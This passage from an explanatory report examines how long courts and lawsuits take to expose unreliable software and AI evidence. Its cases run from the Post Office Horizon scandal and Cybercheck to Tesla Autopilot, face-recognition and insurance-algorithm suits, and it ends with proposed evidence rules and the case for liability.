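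Whether a technique is new matters partly because precedent preserves whatever the first courts decide. Precedent has kept bite-mark evidence admissible and lie-detector results inadmissible. *United States v. Iron Cloud* (1999) was the only federal appeal in Risinger's set that ended in a new trial over unreliable prosecution evidence, in this case from a portable breath tester. The appeal court cited other courts' decisions that the tester was unreliable and ordered the new trial without sending the case back for a hearing on it. Courts also find scientific advice easy to accept when it supports what they already do. For example, Shooter found judges citing the National Academies' polygraph report to confirm that lie-detector results should stay out.

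### What a lawsuit can force out

Litigation is of some use for finding bad science. The record supports two claims about this, which need to be kept separate.

The first reason is that litigation rarely produces an experiment that would settle the question. The parties want to win a case and have weeks or months to prepare, while a good study can take years and may help the other side. At Hill's trial, two leading experts testifying for opposite sides agreed that the evidence showed a bite, but later experts say there was none. The main exception in the forensic record is the test fire in Jacksonville, which prosecutors paid for because they expected it to help their case.

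The second claim is that litigation can compel documents and testimony that let other people do the science, as Michael Behn's trial did for bullet-lead analysis. Even a hearing that the defence expects to lose puts the examiner under oath, and anyone can then quote an answer like "zero" from the record.

This second benefit depends on somebody contesting the evidence. A guilty plea produces no cross-examination for a metallurgist to read, and a judge who admits a method without a hearing produces very little. The benefit also depends on the other side having records and having to hand them over. An outsider could at least start testing claims about bullets and bite marks by obtaining some lead or a set of teeth. In the Horizon and Cybercheck cases, the evidence came from software, and much of what an outsider needed to see belonged to the organisations defending that evidence.

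## How long does it take when the evidence comes from software?

Horizon is an accounting system that Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. It was built by the computer company ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of the branches. Their contracts made them pay for losses they caused by carelessness or error, but in practice the Post Office demanded that they make up any shortfall they could not explain.

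Horizon kept a running total of the cash and stock a branch should have, adjusting it for every sale, payment and delivery. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower than the running total, Horizon reported a shortfall. A software error that pushed the total too high therefore looked the same as missing money.

One such fault is named after Dalmellington, in Scotland. In 2015 a sub-postmistress was recording a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed Enter several more times. Horizon recorded four transfers instead of one, and her accounts were wrong by £24,000.

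### More than 900 prosecutions

Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 sub-postmasters and their staff faced prosecution for theft, fraud or false accounting based on Horizon data. The Post Office prosecuted about 700 of these cases itself, which it could do because English law allows private prosecutions. It was also the supposed victim and the investigator, and it decided which Horizon records the defence would get.

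Many defendants never had a trial. A branch could not start a new accounting period until its accounts balanced, so a sub-postmaster who could not find a missing £5,000 either paid it or committed false accounting by declaring cash that was not there. The Post Office would often drop a theft charge if the defendant admitted the lesser offence of false accounting, and then no court had to consider why the money had gone missing.

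Those who did fight lacked key documents, including Fujitsu's log of known errors, which had thousands of entries. Fujitsu's engineers could also change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, and the Post Office denied for years that this was possible. Helpline staff often told callers that nobody else was having trouble.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, lost her case even though she had an expert. The Post Office accused her of stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more Horizon data, and judges let the case go ahead without it. Days before her trial in October 2010, a Post Office lawyer received a report about a recently discovered fault, but the defence did not. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

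The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in May 2009. Under pressure from members of Parliament, the Post Office hired forensic accountants, who reported in July 2013 that two faults had affected 76 branches. The same month a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known about faults and had not told the courts. Jenkins later said that nobody had explained an expert witness's duties to him. The prosecutions dwindled after Clarke's advice, but people already convicted did not see it until late 2020.

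### The civil action and the appeals

In 2016 a group led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster, sued the Post Office. The group grew to 555 claimants, and a litigation funder paid for the case in return for a share of any winnings.

Mr Justice Fraser gave two main judgments. In March 2019 he ruled on the contracts, holding that the Post Office could not simply treat every shortfall as the sub-postmaster's debt. In December he ruled on the software, finding that Horizon's faults had caused false shortfalls many times and that the version in use until 2010 was not remotely robust. He compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

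Criminal appeals followed quickly. A court cleared six people in December 2020, and on 23 April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 more convictions, including Misra's. The judges held that the Post Office's failure to investigate Horizon and disclose its problems had made fair trials impossible. They upheld three other convictions because those cases had not depended on Horizon.

Hundreds of people still had not appealed, some because they no longer trusted the courts and others because they had lost their papers. Courts had quashed only about a hundred convictions by January 2024, when a television drama about Bates made the scandal a national issue. That May, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own. Ministers accepted that this would probably clear some guilty people too.

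No national scientific body reviewed Horizon, so Fraser's second judgment has to stand in for the scientific rejection. On that basis, the detection delay was about 20 years. The repair delay was 16 months for Misra and nearly four and a half years for those who had to wait for Parliament.

### Why did the civil action succeed?

The case of Lee Castleton suggests that civil courts are not necessarily better than criminal ones at exposing unreliable software evidence. In 2005 the Post Office sued him in a civil court over about £25,000 missing from his branch in Yorkshire. He blamed Horizon and represented himself. In January 2007 the judge found that the shortfall was real and ordered him to pay costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

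Castleton lacked money and fellow claimants. The Bates case settled for £57.75 million, but lawyers and the funder took about £46 million, which left roughly £21,000 for each claimant. No one with a £25,000 shortfall could have paid for such a case alone. Having many claimants also changed how the evidence looked. One sub-postmaster with an unexplained loss may well be a thief, but losses among several hundred sub-postmasters, most with clean records and all using the same new system, need a different explanation.

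The money paid for the experts' time, and the court's orders gave them access to the records. The Post Office had resisted handing over the error log, arguing that it was irrelevant and belonged to Fujitsu. Once the claimants' expert had the log and many thousands of Fujitsu's support records, he could trace particular faults to particular branches. Even the Post Office's expert accepted that about a dozen faults had left lasting errors in branch accounts.

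Fraser also had a different question to decide, which was whether Horizon worked, and he held a trial lasting months about it. A criminal jury had to decide whether one person had stolen some money, and doubts about the software were a side issue that the defence had to raise.

So the Bates case was closer to a public inquiry paid for by private investors than to an ordinary test by opposing parties. It came too late to prevent any convictions, because the prosecutions had stopped before the claim began. The accountants' report and Clarke's advice had done more to stop the prosecutions, and neither came out of a trial.

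### Capture

Some sub-postmasters had been through the same thing with older software. From 1992 the Post Office offered branches a program called Capture, which came on floppy disks and ran on a personal computer. Branches used it until Horizon replaced it.

Hardly anyone outside those branches had heard of Capture until the Horizon scandal revived interest in old convictions. In 2024, investigators working for the government found a reasonable likelihood that Capture had created false shortfalls. The law quashing the Horizon convictions does not cover Capture, so people convicted on its figures, or their families, must appeal individually.

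A jury in Kent convicted Patricia Owen of theft in 1998, and she died in 2003. Hers was the first Capture case to be sent back to the Court of Appeal. A computer expert hired by her defence had called Capture "an accident waiting to happen", but the jury did not hear from him. The Post Office has opposed Capture appeals. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reported in June that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the convictions were unsafe.

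The 2024 finding came 26 years after Owen's conviction. Old software is also harder to investigate than an old bullet, because the disks, the computers and the branch's records may all be gone.

### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made it harder for Horizon defendants to challenge the evidence. Under a 1984 statute, a prosecutor who wanted to use a computer printout had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing this rule without replacing it. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, and that certifying complicated systems was becoming impractical.

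Parliament repealed the rule in 1999. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right" unless shown otherwise. If the defence produces evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

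A sub-postmaster's only evidence of a malfunction was the shortfall itself, which the Post Office took as evidence of theft. Fujitsu's error log held better evidence, but the defence had to explain why the log was relevant before it could get it, and could hardly do that without having seen it.

The 1984 rule probably would not have protected them by itself. In 1993 Britain's highest court held that a store detective with no expertise in computers could satisfy it by testifying that the shop's tills were working. The Post Office could presumably have found someone to say the same about Horizon. And the rule was still in force in 1998, when the jury convicted Patricia Owen.

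A more useful reform would require disclosure. In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and several computer scientists proposed that anyone relying on software in court should first hand over the record of its known errors and explain how they manage those errors. A large program always contains some faults, so it is more helpful to ask which faults could have produced a particular figure than whether the program was "working".

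In January 2025 the UK government asked for views on whether to change the presumption. It was wary of restoring the old rule, which could now require proof of reliability for every text message and e-mail. It suggested that any change cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of a fraud-detection program, but not evidence that a device merely records. The call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. On its official page, the government promises to publish a summary of the responses but gives no decision.

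### Reading the source code

The UK government proposed to treat a breathalyser as a device that "merely records" data. That is hard to justify, because a breathalyser does a good deal of calculation. It measures how much infrared light a breath sample absorbs, or the current from a chemical reaction, and a program converts the measurements into an alcohol level.

Drivers accused of drink-driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by the German company Dräger, and asked for its source code, the instructions written by its programmers. Dräger first refused because the code was a trade secret, but eventually let two outside firms examine it, one for each side.

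The defence's firm reported that an automatic checking tool had flagged more than 19,000 possible errors. Most of these were probably harmless, since such tools also flag untidy code that works. One of the firm's more specific findings was that the program averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on. With four readings, the last counts for half the final figure and the first for only an eighth. This is an odd way to take an average, although later readings may be more accurate because the air comes from deeper in the lungs.

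The review also found a fault that could produce a wrong result when the police took a third breath sample. In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's highest court approved the tester in general but ordered a correction to the program. The outcome disappointed many defence lawyers, but it was a good use of a court because the judges dealt with the fault without trusting the machine blindly or throwing out thousands of sound results, and they did so in less than twenty years.

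A DNA program did worse in a similar review. New York City's crime laboratory wrote the Forensic Statistical Tool to calculate how strongly a mixed DNA sample pointed to a suspect, and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. In 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ordered the laboratory to give the code to the defence in a gun case. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist, found that the program sometimes dropped part of the DNA data from its calculation without telling the user. The laboratory said the effect was small, but it had added this step after testing the program, so the published tests covered a slightly different version from the one used for evidence in court.

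Reading the code is a good way to find this kind of mismatch between what a program does and what its makers say it does. The program still needs to be tested on samples with known answers, because a correctly programmed method can still be wrong. Bullet-lead analysis, for example, was unreliable even though its chemistry was sound.

### Cybercheck

Cybercheck failed much more quickly. Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sold it to American police as an automated search of public internet data. The company said it could build a suspect's "cyber profile" and find wireless devices that the profile had connected to, which would place the suspect near a crime. In one Texas murder investigation from 2021, the body had been found in a field by a road. A Cybercheck report said that a suspect's profile had connected to a LaserJet printer, and gave the accuracy of this finding as 97.25 per cent.

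The police in Akron, Ohio, agreed to pay $25,000 from April 2022 for 50 cases and 40 hours of "real time intelligence", according to NBC News reporting collected by the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The Week's *Questions arise over the use of an AI crime-fighting tool* reported that nearly 300 agencies in 40 states had used the tool in almost 8,000 cases by 2023.

Two of the earliest known trials took place in the county around Akron. Lawyers for Salah Mahdi and Adarus Black, who were accused of separate murders, did not challenge the Cybercheck reports. Juries convicted both men, and an appeal court upheld the convictions.

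Other lawyers objected, demanding the source code and asking how anyone could check the results. In one case, Cybercheck had supposedly detected the same profile on the same routers, at the same time of day and the same number of times, on two different days. According to the AI Incident Database, local prosecutors first withdrew Cybercheck evidence in late 2022 or early 2023, from four murder cases. In 2023 a New York judge barred it because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable.

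Cybercheck's founder, Adam Mosher, has said the software is more than 90 per cent accurate. He was also its expert witness, and his record was easier to check than the software. He told a court in Boulder, Colorado, that he had testified as an expert in two Canadian cases. The defence lawyer hired private investigators to look into this claim, and prosecutors then dropped the charges. Lawyers elsewhere accused him of lying under oath.

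Judges handling several Ohio murder cases ruled that prosecutors could use Cybercheck's reports only if the company behind the software gave the defence its source code. Prosecutors appealed, and in September 2024 an appeal court held that a trial judge had been wrong to exclude the reports, for reasons unrelated to whether Cybercheck worked. By then, prosecutors had already decided not to use the reports in several of the county's murder cases, according to a *WIRED* investigation reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

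| | Horizon | Capture | Cybercheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known use in court | About 1999 | By 1998 | 2022 |
| First official finding against it | 2019 (High Court) | 2024 (government review) | 2023 (New York judge) |
| Time between them | About 20 years | At least 26 years | About 1 year |
| First relief for a convicted person | 2020 | Appeals contested in June 2026 | None known |

Several differences help explain the gap. The Cybercheck defendants were mostly accused of murder, so their lawyers had good reason to spend time on one report, whereas a sub-postmaster facing a short sentence had good reason to plead guilty. American prosecutors had to show that a new method was reliable, while English courts presumed reliability. Prosecutors could also give up Cybercheck easily, because they had bought it from a small outside company and many had other evidence. The Post Office, however,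 ran its whole business on Horizon, and admitting that the system was unreliable would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions and on the large sums already collected from sub-postmasters.

The comparison makes the courts look somewhat better than they should, because Cybercheck also made claims that an informed person could see were doubtful. A program that was right 95 per cent of the time, sold by a respectable company and presented by a careful witness, would have been much harder to expose. No court or laboratory measured how often Cybercheck was wrong. Its reports also influenced cases long before trial. New York state police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 complaint charging a man with a murder committed twenty years earlier, and News 12 obtained messages showing that an investigator knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence.

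### Proposed Rule 707

When Mosher testified as an expert, a judge could apply the reliability test in Rule 702 or its state equivalent. It is less clear what happens when nobody testifies as an expert. A police officer might run a face-recognition program, print the result and show it to the jury without knowing how the program works. Rule 702 covers expert testimony, which the officer is not offering.

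In November 2024, the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal rules of evidence decided to start writing a rule for evidence from software. One member, Judge Richard Sullivan, worried that with some systems "there's no witness who's able to explain how the machine can learn", according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules*. The resulting draft, proposed Rule 707, applied when a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert and the same conclusion would fall under Rule 702 if a human witness gave it. A judge could admit the evidence only if it met Rule 702's four requirements. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments.

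The committee's parent body approved the draft for public comment on 10 June 2025 (National Law Review, *Decoding Proposed Rule 707*, 2025). Two hearings and more than 70 written comments followed (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Meeting Agenda*, 2026).

Supporters wanted AI output to face the same test as expert testimony. The American College of Trial Lawyers argued that the two often serve the same purpose, and that parties will otherwise use software to avoid the test. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that prosecutors were already presenting AI evidence without experts.

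Opponents objected to the rule for different reasons. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the existing rules on experts already deal with complicated computer analysis (Lexvisio, 2026). The Justice Department took a similar view and thought the proposal addressed speculative future needs (Williams, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for business interests, argued that "machine-generated" covers far more than AI and that the rule's text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence.

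The last objection is that a rule setting conditions for evidence without an expert can look like permission to do without one. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts already allow this, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, the rule would add a test where there is now little or none. The redundancy argument is weaker, because if Rule 702 already covers such evidence, saying so does little harm, and the committee itself thinks the point is unclear.

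On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule, but it kept working on a new version, which Furman (2026) set out in full in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Under this version, a party offering AI evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. An explanatory note tells judges to consider whether independent evaluators have had access to the system, what records it keeps, and whether someone tested it in conditions like those of the case. The note also suggests telling jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine", which is nearly the opposite of the English presumption.

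The note would have helped defendants like Misra, but the new version of the rule might not have applied to them. After complaints that the rule was too broad, the committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. An accounting program that adds up a branch's cash does none of these in the ordinary sense. Cybercheck would fit the definition, but Mosher testified as an expert, so Rule 702 already covered his evidence. The revised rule is meant to close a real gap, but neither of these failures happened because of that gap.

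The committee has also drafted a rule for deepfakes, fabricated recordings that a party passes off as genuine. A party who claims an item is fake would first have to offer some evidence of this, and the other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. This problem differs from Horizon's because it concerns where a recording came from, not whether a program calculates correctly.

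Technical experts discussed deepfakes with the committee in Boston on 15 October 2026. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI-generated images in the future. The committee had planned to decide at the meeting whether either rule was needed. Neither has been adopted, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if the committee revives Rule 707, the estimate in Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) implies that the rule could not take effect before mid-2029, about six years after the committee began studying AI.

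The main argument for waiting is that courts have seen few cases, and a committee should be careful about writing rules for problems that hardly exist. In an early 2026 survey of federal judges, only 15 of 931 respondents said a party had challenged a recording as a deepfake. But the survey could count only the fakes that somebody noticed and challenged. One judge mentioned a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recording had led to a federal indictment, which prosecutors later dropped without giving a reason on the record. A survey of English judges in 2005 would probably have found few successful challenges to Horizon, though the Post Office was prosecuting about one sub-postmaster a week at the time.

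## How long have lawsuits over AI systems taken to reveal what went wrong?

Prosecutors used Horizon and Cybercheck as evidence against people accused of crimes. In a newer group of American lawsuits, people who say an AI system harmed them sue the company or city that made or used it.

A lawsuit over an AI system can make a failure public, reveal its technical cause, or lead a court to find somebody at fault, and any of these can happen without the others. The six suits in the table cover driver assistance, face recognition, health insurance, hiring and chatbots. The intervals in brackets are measured from the failure, and the last column gives each suit's status in early December 2026.

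| Lawsuit | Failure | Filed | First internal evidence made public | Court finding of fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Fatal crash, April 2019 | April 2021 (2 years) | By June 2025 (6 years 2 months) | August 2025 (6 years 3 months) | On appeal |
| *Williams v. Detroit* | Wrongful arrest, January 2020 | April 2021 (1 year 3 months) | By April 2023 (3 years 3 months) | None | Settled June 2024 (4 years 5 months) |
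| *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* | Payment for care stopped, July 2022 | November 2023 (1 year 4 months) | March 2023, by journalists (8 months) | None | Open |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Not yet established | February 2023 | None known | None | Open |
| *Mendoza v. Tesla* | Fatal crash, February 2023 | 2024 | None known | None | Settled September 2026 (3 years 6 months) |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Death, February 2024 | October 2024 (8 months) | None known | None | Settled January 2026 (1 year 11 months) |

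Six recent cases are too few for a reliable average. The four that reached a verdict or settlement took less than three years on average from filing, but the two still open have already lasted longer than that. Counting only finished cases therefore makes lawsuits look faster than they are, and the exoneration figures have the same bias.

The table also leaves out failures that nobody sued over. According to testimony submitted to the Oregon Legislature, 65 deaths involving versions of Tesla's driver-assistance software had been reported by October 2025. Only a few of those deaths have led to a trial.

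### The missing crash data in *Benavides*

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is supposed to watch the road. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go 62 miles an hour, faster than Autopilot would have gone there by itself. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, killing her and seriously injuring him.

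Her family sued Tesla three days before the second anniversary of the crash. They most needed the "collision snapshot", a recording of what the car's cameras had detected. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers almost immediately and then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla said for years that it did not have the data. A police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre two months after the crash, but the technician there told him the files were corrupted.

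In the summer of 2024 the family's lawyers got the computers back from the police. They enlisted a hacker known as greentheonly and negotiated with Tesla for some time over how he could access the data. That October, five and a half years after the crash, they flew him to Miami, where he found the snapshot within minutes. Tesla then said that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said the snapshot helped Tesla's case by showing that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay what the family had spent recovering it.

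The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead. At 62 miles an hour, a car covers 170 feet in just under two seconds. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the car also detected a stop sign and the edge of the road but did not sound an alarm or apply its emergency brakes.

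Nobody has publicly established why. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had switched off the emergency braking, and the family's own engineering expert never firmly concluded that the brakes should have come on.

The jury could find Tesla at fault without answering that question, because the family's case was about the design of Autopilot and the warnings that came with it. The owner's manual said the steering feature was only for highways and similar roads, yet drivers could switch it on elsewhere. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in the three months he had owned the car. He often got Autopilot back by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that Bloom let the jury consider the design and warning claims but dismissed the claim of a manufacturing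 defect.

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67 per cent of the blame on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla, which it ordered to pay $243 million (Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025)). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed, and in July the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argued that the company had done nothing to deserve the $200 million in punitive damages included in that sum. The appeals court could still overturn the only finding of fault in the table.

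### Settlements that end the inquiry

Angulo and the Benavides family said they had turned down "a lot of money" from Tesla because the offer was confidential and they wanted the public to know what had happened. Few families could afford to risk refusing such an offer. Thadani and Siddiqui counted at least four other suits over Tesla's driver assistance that the company had settled before trial, and it has settled more since. *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the company settled one over a pedestrian's death in Arizona in 2023.

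*Mendoza* arose from a crash in February 2023, when a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine stopped across the lanes of a California motorway. The crash killed the driver, Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, and badly injured his brother. A judge allowed part of the family's case about Tesla's marketing to go ahead, but this suit also ended in a confidential settlement before a jury heard it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). It therefore produced no public explanation of why the car did not stop for the fire engine.

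Evidence that comes out before a settlement can still be useful. Walter Huang died in California in 2018 when his Tesla crashed on Autopilot. In his family's suit, a senior Autopilot engineer had to testify under oath about a 2016 video that appeared to show a Tesla driving itself. Fortune (2023) described the testimony in January 2023, more than a year before Tesla settled the case in April 2024. By June 2025, the parties in *Benavides* no longer disputed that Tesla had staged parts of the video.

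*Garcia* settled sooner, before any comparable evidence about Character.AI came out. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy) reports that the defendants agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four others. The terms are secret, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

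The suit drew wide attention to the danger because Garcia could describe her son's conversations with the chatbot without needing the company's records. But the conversations don't show why the chatbot responded as it did, or whether the company had tested it with distressed teenagers. Answering those questions would have required the company's internal documents or its engineers' testimony, and the public has seen neither.

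### A face match in Detroit

In October 2018 somebody stole watches worth $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a grainy image from the shop's camera through a face-recognition program, which picked out Robert Williams's driving-licence photograph. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and two young daughters, and he spent thirty hours in a cell. He learned about the program only because an officer said during questioning that the computer must have got it wrong. Somebody who was arrested in the same way but not told about the program might never have known that there was a failure to sue over.

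Williams made the error public five months later, when the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint with the police on his behalf. He did not sue until April 2021. The suit forced Detroit to hand over records and answer questions, and its answers showed that it had had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers in the dangers of misusing it (the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*). By April 2023 his lawyers were using these findings to support a second man who had sued over a similar arrest (ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*).

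The suit also drew attention to a weakness in how police checked a match. Officers would put the matched person's photo in a line-up and ask a witness to pick the thief. Because the program had selected that person for looking like the thief, the witness was quite likely to pick the same person, giving police what looked like a second piece of evidence. The ACLU of Michigan says this procedure led to every known wrongful arrest from face recognition in the city.

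Of the six suits, *Williams* probably revealed the most about what went wrong, although it did not show why the program had ranked the plaintiff's photograph so highly. Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000. It agreed to stop making arrests or holding line-ups based only on face-recognition results, and to audit its cases back to 2017. The federal court can enforce these terms for four years, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. No court ruled that the city was at fault, but the settlement probably did more to prevent further wrongful arrests than a payment alone would have.

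### Why the UnitedHealth plaintiffs cannot see the source code

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, owns a program called nH Predict. It compares a patient with six million others in a database to predict when the patient will be ready to leave a nursing home. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and the program predicted a stay of 15 days. UnitedHealth's insurance arm stopped paying a few days after the predicted stay ended, when she still could not put weight on the leg. She appealed, and in November a judge ordered full payment.

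Her appeal took only about three months, but it settled one patient's bill and did not examine the program. The journalists Ross and Herman (2023) did examine it. They obtained records and internal messages in which staff complained that managers had overruled them when they tried to keep very sick patients in care. In November 2023 they revealed that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told its staff to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's predictions. Families of former patients sued the day that story appeared. One of those patients was Gene Lokken, whose coverage UnitedHealth had cut off in July 2022.

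Three years later, the suit has made little new information public. UnitedHealth did not file its formal answer until March 2025. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered it to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company wanted from it and whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement. But the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) excused the company from producing the source code, the data or the rules behind the program.

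The court reached that result because most of the families' other claims had failed, leaving claims for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had told its customers that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions, so the court has to decide whether they did. UnitedHealth says they did and that nH Predict is only a guide. These claims depend on who made the decisions, not on the program's accuracy, so the families could win without anyone learning how often it is wrong.

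Under *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the families' case is due to be ready for trial on 6 December 2027, more than four years after filing. A Senate subcommittee moved faster. It reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealth and two other insurers and published its findings in October 2024, 17 months before the court's order. The court cited the Senate report when explaining why the families should have older documents.

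*Mobley v. Workday* is at a similar stage, but less evidence is available from outside the lawsuit. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his forties, sued in February 2023, saying the software discriminated against applicants like him. In May 2025 a judge let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls the standard the judge found Mobley had met a "low bar". Workday then argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from this kind of bias. The court let the age claims continue, and in June 2026 it again refused to dismiss most of the case (GPA's *[US] Judge denies Workday's application to dismiss hiring bias allegations* (2026)).

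The parties have spent nearly four years arguing over who may sue, where, and under which law, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. A rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, but this kind of discrimination shows up only in the records of thousands of applicants. Unlike Williams, who knew he had not stolen any watches, Mobley needs the lawsuit to find out whether there was a failure at all.

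### Who found the problem first?

In most of these cases, someone had exposed the same problem, or a very similar one, before the lawsuit produced any evidence. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated a fatal 2016 Autopilot crash in Florida and criticised Tesla in September 2017 for letting drivers use the system on roads it was not designed for. That was 19 months before McGee's crash. Road-safety regulators began investigating Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles in August 2021, 18 months before Mendoza died in such a crash.

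Researchers' tests of face recognition came before the lawsuits. In December 2019, a month before Williams's arrest, the National Institute of Standards and Technology reported that many programs wrongly matched Black faces more often than white ones. A family could not have learned from these warnings what happened in a particular crash or arrest, but the warnings did show that a general weakness could be found without a lawsuit.

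Several of the systems also changed before any court ruled. After a long federal investigation, Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023, 20 months before the *Benavides* verdict, and sent out a software update. The following April, the regulator opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Detroit's police chief told the Metro Times that his department had raised its standards after Williams's arrest. Those changes did not stop Detroit police from wrongly arresting a woman for carjacking in 2023 after another face-recognition match.

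Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a year after Garcia sued and three months before she settled. Her suit very likely contributed, but it is hard to say how much, because federal regulators had also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.

UnitedHealth's case is less encouraging. Since January 2024, federal rules have required insurers like UnitedHealth to consider each patient's circumstances and not rely on an algorithm alone. But government inspectors who looked at requests from June 2024 found that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of the appealed refusals to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities, according to a letter to the company from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). That suggests many of the refusals were wrong, although people probably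 appeal the strongest cases. The figure also covers admissions, whereas the lawsuit is mainly about how long patients may stay.

Tesla's crash data can come out much faster when an investigator has the power to demand them. In June 2026 a family in Katy, Texas, sued Tesla after a Model 3 crashed into their house and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver said he had been using Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Within six months of the suit, the National Transportation Safety Board had found that he had fully pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). That finding may well help Tesla, but the family learned it years earlier in their case than the Benavides family learned what McGee's car had detected.

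## Can lawsuits after the fact be relied on to catch AI failures?

Governments can deal with AI failures through liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation afterwards. They can also use prior regulation, which makes a company test a system, seek approval or disclose its risks before anyone uses it. Lawsuits over AI have so far taken years to reveal what went wrong, when they have revealed it at all. But people who favour liability mainly want the threat of a trial to make companies find the faults before anyone sues.

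### The case for liability

AI developers take risks with other people's lives and property, and often do not bear the cost when something goes wrong. Economists call such a cost an externality. The law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes the textbook remedy, which is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. (Tort law deals with compensation for injuries.)

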